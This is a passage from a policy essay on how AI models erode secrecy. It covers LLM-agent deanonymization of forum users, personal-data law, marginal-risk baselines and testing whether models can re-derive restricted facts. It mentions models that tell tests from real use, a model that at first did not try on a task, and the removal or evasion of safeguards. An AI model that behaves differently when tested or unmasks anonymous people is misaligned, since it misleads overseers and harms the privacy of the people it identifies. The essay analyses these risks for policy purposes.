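Several inferred attributes together can identify the writer. The profiling agent described earlier built a profile from a name and an affiliation. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, using an AI agent to identify people from their posts. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave the agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent named 67% of the users correctly, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

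They also tried the agent on 33 interviews from a set that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. It named 11 of the scientists interviewed, and nine of the names appeared to be correct, although the researchers had to judge this by hand.

Lermen and colleagues tried to link 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When they required 99% of the matches to be correct, their system linked 45.1% of the profiles, while a method adapted from an older attack on anonymized Netflix ratings linked 0.1%. In a separate test with Reddit users who discussed films, the system tried to match two sets of posts by the same person. It rarely succeeded when the person had mentioned only one film in both sets, but it matched nearly half of those who had mentioned ten or more.

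The average anonymous account is probably harder to identify than these success rates suggest. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and careful users reveal less. Every profile in the main matching tests also had a counterpart to find. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could already have used the same clues. The models have mainly reduced the derivation cost, which had protected people whom nobody would have paid an investigator to find.

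By November 2026, researchers were testing whether a model could name an author from one text alone. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of Gemini 4 without web access or a list of candidates. For 1,258 Reddit comments, the share of usernames that the two Claude models got right varied widely between communities. A model without a search tool can hardly produce a username that was not in its training data, so the correct answers probably combine memory with inference.

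### Whether an inference counts as personal data

Laws on official statistics mostly protect what people told the government. The US census law, for example, forbids publications that would let someone identify the data a particular person provided. *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) considers when inferring such data counts as disclosure. Revealing a person's answer is clearly a disclosure, but it is less clear whether a reader who is 99% or 95% sure of the answer has learned it, since even a random guess at a yes-or-no answer would be right half the time. The paper proposes counting only inferences that erode confidentiality as disclosures, and letting each agency decide how certain an inference must be.

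European data protection law is broader. The General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether or not that person supplied it. The EU's Court of Justice has applied this definition to some conclusions about people but not others. In 2014, it held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not itself the applicant's personal data, but in 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's. California's privacy statute is more explicit, and lists the inferences a company draws to profile a consumer as personal information. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers may ask to see these inferences, although the company doesn't have to reveal its trade secrets.

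One reason to count inferences as disclosures is that they can hurt a person as much as a leak can, but almost any text supports some sensitive inference. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules for sensitive data applied. If this reasoning covers whatever a model can infer, the stricter rules will apply to more data as models improve. A rule based on Bostrom's wording would expand in the same way.

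A broad definition also doesn't make the rules apply to everyone. The European regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, so it may not apply to someone who uses an open-weight model at home to find out which neighbor writes an anonymous blog, as long as they keep the answer to themselves.

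## What a workable definition would need

The rules for the seven kinds of secret apply to different things and differ in how they treat someone who finds a fact independently.

| Kind of secret | What the rule attaches to | How it treats independent discovery | What rederivation does to it | What else still blocks harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons information | The content, whoever has it | Covers it | The rule still applies, but officials may never hear of the finding | Plutonium or enriched uranium is hard to get, and building a weapon takes practical skill |
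| Google's quantum circuits | Google's own team | Leaves it free | Ended the secrecy two months after the announcement | Nobody has a large enough quantum computer |
| Weaknesses in encryption | Two companies' findings, and what customers may ask Claude to do | Leaves it free without Claude | Any laboratory with a comparable model could end the secrecy | The attacks aren't yet practical, and users are replacing the algorithms |
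| Software flaws | People who agreed to an embargo | Leaves it free | Makes long embargoes fail | Users can install a fix |
| Hazardous biology | The text and sequences in a model's training data | Leaves readers and other developers free | A model may infer what the filter removed, or find it online | Laboratory work takes skill, equipment and materials |
| Trade secrets | People who promised secrecy or took the secret improperly | Expressly allows it | The owner loses its lead, and perhaps its legal protection | Patents, contracts and a well-known brand protect some owners |
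| Personal data | The publisher of statistics, or any information about a person | Varies between laws | Makes it cheap to identify people from what they write | Very little, except posting less |

The barriers in the last column affect how much it matters when a secret fails. Someone who works out a bomb design still needs plutonium, but someone who identifies an anonymous blogger needs nothing more. Some of these barriers can also be strengthened. For example, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's December guidance told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

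None of the rules measures how much protection secrecy still adds once a model can derive the fact. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard doesn't either, because it doesn't specify an audience, baseline or date. A definition that stays usable as models improve could call a disclosure hazardous to the extent that it increases the number of people in a named group who could cause a specified harm before a stated date, compared with the number who could do so using the information and models they already have.

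### The audience and its tools

A fact that is useless to one group can be dangerous in the hands of another. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains how this affects what to publish. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated organizations, researchers can share an easy discovery widely, because those attackers probably have it already and defenders will benefit. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy discovery is risky, because many of them would never have made it themselves. A rule that refers only to "the public" or "an adversary" doesn't distinguish between these groups.

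The baseline has to describe what the chosen group can do today. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around this comparison. They call the difference marginal risk, meaning the additional risk that an open-weight model creates compared with existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. An analyst who follows the framework takes six steps:

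1. Name the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Describe the risk that already exists.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six couldn't show that open models had made anything worse, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

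The framework also shows why a baseline must record how much effort something takes, as well as whether it is possible. Image-editing software had long let skilled people make fake intimate pictures of others. Open-weight models let people without those skills do it, so Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable, even though the harm was old. A baseline that recorded only whether such pictures were possible would not have shown this change.

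Derivation cost measures that effort. It should be stated for the named group, because $100,000 of computing is a small expense for a government but more than most individuals can afford. A practical way to combine its parts is to estimate the share of the group that has enough time, money, computing power and skill to finish the derivation.

The baseline should include open-weight models with their safeguards removed, because users can remove them. It should also include closed models as they behave in practice. If customers can easily get around a refusal, it makes the restricted knowledge only a little harder to derive.

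### A date for testing again

Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open-weight models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. They explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. By November 2026, maintainers had apparently patched only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. This makes one of the assumptions look doubtful. It doesn't prove the 2024 judgment wrong, but someone should redo the assessment.

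A rough date for the next test follows from the derivation cost. If a fact now costs C to derive, secrecy stops being worthwhile at a cost of C₀, and better tools halve the cost every h months, then the cost will reach the limit after

h × log₂(C / C₀)

months. Take a fact that needs three person-years of work, and Quist's limit of one person-year. If the work halves every 12 months, the fact reaches the limit after about 19 months. The US Energy Department's five-year cycle for rechecking its classification guides would miss this by more than three years.

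The effort needed to rederive a secret doesn't fall smoothly, however. A new model may remove most of the work in a day, so a calendar date isn't enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a baseline comparison made at release doesn't establish how much harm may follow, partly because users can train the model further. It recommends explicit triggers for repeating an evaluation. For a secret, the obvious triggers are the release of a stronger model, a large fall in prices and the publication of a related technique.

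### Existence, idea and detail

In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralize. According to Lewis and colleagues, the researchers published the finding but asked the journal's permission to withhold the genetic sequence. That made it harder for an attacker to obtain the toxin, but it also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. Withholding the sequence also protected a partly mistaken claim from scrutiny. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

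The researchers decided separately whether to reveal that the toxin existed and whether to reveal its details. A definition should require this separation, because the two disclosures can differ in how much they help someone rederive the knowledge. News that Google's quantum circuits existed was enough to attract rivals. Knowing that a common program has a flaw helps very little, but a hint about where to look may be nearly enough to find it.

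As models improve, the value of withholding a method's details and the value of withholding news of its existence change at different rates. If a model can turn an idea into a working method within an hour, withholding the details delays others by at most an hour. News that a solution exists may still be valuable, because people can use it to decide which problem deserves computing time. A secrecy rule that protects the details but allows the discovery to be announced may then protect the less important information.

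### Help that contains no secret

A model can help someone cause harm without any single answer containing restricted information. For example, it could choose between two suppliers, spot an error in a calculation or explain why an experiment failed. A rule that only prohibits certain statements won't cover this kind of help.

The definition therefore has to measure what people can do after using the model, rather than which facts it showed them. The biology trials did this by comparing novices who had models with novices who had only the internet. The same measure can cover a leaked report, a published paper and a model release, because all three change what a group of people can do.

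Models also help defenders, but the definition counts only the harm. Kembery calls for estimates of net marginal uplift, which would subtract the help defenders get. If a model makes a cyberattack easier to launch but also easier to stop, the net effect may be small. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, since it provides no way to weigh benefits against risks. Anyone who uses the definition to make a decision will need a separate estimate of how much secrecy hinders doctors, engineers and other honest users.

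### Running the test without revealing the answer

Testing whether a secret is still hard to derive requires asking people or models to derive it, and the request may reveal what the secret is about. If an official types the request into a company's chatbot, the company receives a record of what the government wants to know.

An agency can avoid this by running open-weight models on its own computers, but the best closed models are usually several months ahead. The nuclear specialists who tested Claude solved the problem by working with Anthropic in a top secret computing environment. For less serious secrets, an agency could mix each real question with many invented ones.

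People who don't know the answer would run the sessions, and judges who do would score the results, much as in the Nth Country Experiment.

Announcing that models can derive a particular fact invites people to try. An agency could instead test 40 facts together and report only that models had derived 12. A reader would then know that about 30% of such secrets were no longer safe, but not which ones. Outsiders would have to trust the agency's scoring, though a zero-knowledge proof might reduce that need when software can do the scoring. The forged proof of a quantum circuit showed that outsiders must also be able to examine that software.

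### Why information theory is not enough

Claude Shannon's theory of information, published in 1948, might seem to offer a ready-made measure of how much a disclosure reveals. Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy:

H(X) = E[log₂ (1 / P(X))]

P(X) is the probability of the outcome that occurs, and E means the average over all outcomes. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, while something already certain has an entropy of zero.

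Suppose a puzzle book asks for the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633. Only 89 and 97 fit. Once the product is known, the entropy of the answer is zero, so by Shannon's measure the solutions page contains no information. The same is true of a 600-digit product, although no published method lets an ordinary computer find its factors in a useful time.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would know every consequence of the public record as soon as it read it. A restricted fact that followed from public facts would therefore tell the observer nothing new, though a real laboratory might take years to find it.

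Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of secrecy. In Shannon secrecy, even an unlimited reasoner can't find the answer, because the evidence fits every possible answer equally well. In Dwork and Naor's example of a secret digit, the clue fits every digit equally well until the table appears, so no future model could find the digit from the clue alone. In computational secrecy, the evidence determines the answer, but finding it takes more computing power than anyone has. Most encryption relies on this weaker kind, which lasts only until somebody finds a faster method or builds a faster machine.

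Scientific secrets that follow from public facts resemble computational secrecy. A result that depends on a missing measurement is closer to Shannon secrecy, since reasoning can't replace the measurement. Shannon's theory can therefore help us determine whether anyone could derive a fact from the public record, but we can't use it to estimate how long that would take.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for limited reasoners. They consider every program that runs within a time limit T and look for the program P that minimizes

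|P| + E[log₂ (1 / P(X))]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is called epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with a given amount of computing time can learn. The second is called time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

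A pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret key into a long stream of random-looking bits, shows the difference. If a generator turns 128 secret bits into a million, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 128 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with a realistic time limit, the time-bounded entropy, or apparent randomness, is close to the full million, while the epiplexity, or learnable structure, is tiny. With a larger time limit, the same data might reveal more structure, much as a stronger model finds more in the same library.

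The measure also has a version for one quantity given another. This suggests formally defining how hard a restricted fact is to derive as the smallest time limit at which its time-bounded entropy, given the public record, falls close to zero. This definition works reasonably well for private keys, because every user has a different one and no short program can contain them all.

The measure fails for a single fixed fact. The critical mass of uranium-235 is a number of a few digits, and a program with those digits written into it can print them instantly. By this measure, the fact would take almost no computation, although the wartime laboratories needed years to establish it. The measure also depends on the best program that exists mathematically, whether or not anyone has found it, so the discoveries of attack programs that Anthropic and OpenAI announced would not have changed the measure.

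In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate their quantities by training neural networks, so their results reflect programs that somebody can produce. But they measure whole datasets. Measuring the effort needed to derive an individual secret still requires trials in which people and models try to work it out.

### A thousand would-be attackers

Suppose 1,000 people want to cause a particular harm, and ten of them can already derive the fact they need. If the government published the fact, 200 could use it. The other 800 would still lack the equipment, money or skill. Publication would therefore add 190 capable attackers.

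Then a better model comes out, and 150 people can derive the fact with its help.

| | Before the better model | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers if the fact stays secret | 10 | 150 |
| Capable attackers if it becomes public | 200 | 200 |
| Attackers added by publication | 190 | 50 |

Secrecy is now about a quarter as useful as it was, while the number of capable attackers has grown fifteenfold. An official who looked only at the last row would think the fact had become less of a problem, while one who looked only at the first row might guard it more strictly, although even perfect secrecy could now stop no more than 50 people. The obstacles that hold back the other 800 still work, and extending them would also stop some of the 150, whom secrecy can no longer stop.

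A better model doesn't always reduce the value of secrecy, because it might also help people use the fact. If 150 people could act on the fact without publication and 400 could after it, publication would add 250 attackers, more than before the model existed. Improvements in a model's reasoning raise the number of people who could act without publication, and improvements in its practical advice can raise the number a disclosure would help. Only a test of both can show which effect is larger.

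*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison. It first estimates the risk without language models, from historical rates, past incidents and expert judgment, and then estimates what the models add. Its researchers also tested one of their reviewers, a cybersecurity expert, by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him and the reasons given for those three. An agency that relies on experts to judge what is derivable could check them the same way.

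A definition should state the increase as a number of people, not only as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Rules based on log-odds can also hide this difference.

### Baselines that creep upward

If the baseline includes every available model, each release raises it for the next one. Suppose there are ten capable attackers to begin with, and a rule allows any release that adds no more than 20. Nine permitted releases could bring the total to 190. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome, and finds that developers don't consistently state whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

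A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can meet any such limit by taking smaller steps. A model that would add 100 attackers fails the test, but five successive versions that each add 20 pass it. If ten developers do this, the total rises about ten times as fast.

Companies have an incentive to choose a high baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival.

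The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can use another model. Williams and colleagues reply that this is true only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. A company also can't easily tell how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users regardless of what other models exist.

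Comparing each step with the latest baseline can also leave much of the total increase unexplained. In the example of the 1,000 would-be attackers, the better model and the publication of the fact together raise the number of capable attackers from 10 to 200. Publication adds 50 if the model is already available, and the model adds none if the fact is already public. If the official and the developer each treat the other's action as part of the baseline, together they count only 50 of the 190 additional attackers.

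Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a worker has worked at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can argue that its mine made no difference. Courts in some places would hold every owner liable anyway.

The moral objection in the LessWrong post is that a laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic isn't excused because another laboratory is equally careless. This is a convincing argument against using marginal risk to justify building something dangerous, but a weaker one against using it to evaluate secrecy, because keeping a fact from people who already know it protects nobody.

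A workable definition could therefore use two baselines. A current baseline, which includes the latest models, would show whether withholding a fact still helps. A fixed baseline, such as the situation on January 1, 2023, would show how far the total danger had risen, and passing a set limit would require everyone involved to respond. In the example, publication has an uplift of 50 over the current baseline, and the total increase over the fixed baseline of ten is 190.

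Both baselines would need to be the same for every company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers have no common baseline, so their claims about marginal risk are hard to compare. The current baseline should also include only models that people can already use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. Companies can use forecasts to schedule the next test, but they shouldn't use them to justify a disclosure today.

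### Small disclosures that add up

An attacker may need several pieces of information, which different people publish for different reasons. Lewis and colleagues compare this to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous while many others are missing, and the pieces hardest to discover are the most hazardous.

Suppose an attacker needs three missing pieces and has a 10% chance of working out each one. The chance of getting all three is 0.1%. Publishing one piece raises it to 1%, a second to 10%, and the third to 100%, so the three publications add 0.9, 9 and 90 percentage points. A rule that considered each publication separately would probably allow the first and hold the last author responsible for nearly all of the increase.

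Yet each publication made success ten times as likely. If an agency kept a running total of these multiples, or of their logarithms, the first disclosure would count as much toward the permitted total as the third. Differential privacy similarly adds up the ε values of separate releases. But a theorem justifies that addition, whereas the pieces of a real secret overlap and nobody has a complete list of them. The agency's total would be an estimate, and the list of pieces used to calculate it would itself be worth stealing.

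A better model reduces the protection gained by withholding every piece at once. If the attacker's chance of working out each piece rises from 10% to 50%, the chance of working out all three when none are published rises from 0.1% to 12.5%.

Even a citation can be one of these small disclosures. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately leaves out references to some published work. It argues that linking to a public hazard seems nearly harmless, but that many links together make dangerous details easy for anyone to find. Without those references, however, readers can't check the claims.

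### When anyone who finds a fact can publish it

A good test can still produce bad decisions if each person applies it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of well-meaning people who can each do something that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous fact. Each person makes an imperfect estimate of whether publication would do more good than harm. The fact comes out if even one estimate favors publication, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

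If publication would actually be harmful, and each of N people has an independent probability p of mistakenly judging it beneficial, the chance that somebody publishes is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In one of the paper's examples, the true harm equals one standard deviation of the errors people make in estimating it, so each person has about a 16% chance of publishing. With four people, the chance of a harmful publication is about 50%. By the same formula, it is 97% with 20 people.

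Rederivation makes the curse worse by increasing N, the number of actors who can each disclose a fact. When only a few institutions can work out a fact, they might all stay silent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism only four governments are thought to have known before the staff of *The Progressive* pieced it together. If a model lets hundreds of people derive a fact, each of them can decide whether to publish it. They may all consult the same model about that decision. Their errors then wouldn't be independent, but a mistake by the model could mislead all of them.

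Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. Each person can, for example, suppose that everyone else has decided against publishing and ask whether publishing would still seem worthwhile. In a simple model where the true values and the errors are equally spread out, each person should publish only if their estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations when two people are deciding, or 1 standard deviation when four are.

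Discussing the decision might work better, but it can require telling others the secret, and someone who derived a fact at home may not know who else has found it. A trusted office that accepts confidential reports would help with both problems. Requiring everyone's consent would not help, because the most pessimistic person could then block a harmless publication. Bostrom and colleagues regard such vetoes as the same curse in reverse. This objection also applies to Conjecture's rule for making private projects public.

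The curse also weakens the common excuse that somebody else will publish anyway. With 20 independent finders, somebody else probably will, but if all 20 use that prediction to justify publishing, they make publication certain. The current baseline should therefore count only people who can already use the fact and exclude those who might learn it from a future publication.

### What models can do but tests miss

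The baseline depends on what models can do, and developers often don't know. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections because it couldn't yet determine whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable.

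A failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't derive a fact. The model may not have tried, as happened at first in Anthropic's work on the AES cipher, or it may have been unlucky. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, a test of 20 attempts will miss this about 82% of the time, but an attacker who makes 500 attempts will succeed at least once more than 99% of the time.

An attacker can benefit only if they can tell the right answer from the wrong ones, which is much easier for a code-breaking method than for a bomb design. Testers should therefore allow for many more attempts when an attacker can easily check each result.

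Since uncertainty will remain, the choice of estimate should depend on the decision. Suppose testers think that between 40 and 150 of the 1,000 would-be attackers can already derive a fact, and that 200 could use it after publication. Publication would then enable between 50 and 160 more people to use it. An official deciding whether to publish should give more weight to the possibility of enabling 160, because nobody can withdraw a published fact. An official planning defenses should prepare for the 150 who may already be capable. Using one middle estimate for both decisions could understate both the risk of publishing and the existing danger.

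Lewis and colleagues say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, but they also stress the value of information that reduces the uncertainty. Without new tests, a cautious estimate could keep a fact secret indefinitely. The estimate should therefore expire on the date set for the next test, and an agency that wants to keep the fact secret after that should have to produce new evidence that secrecy still works.
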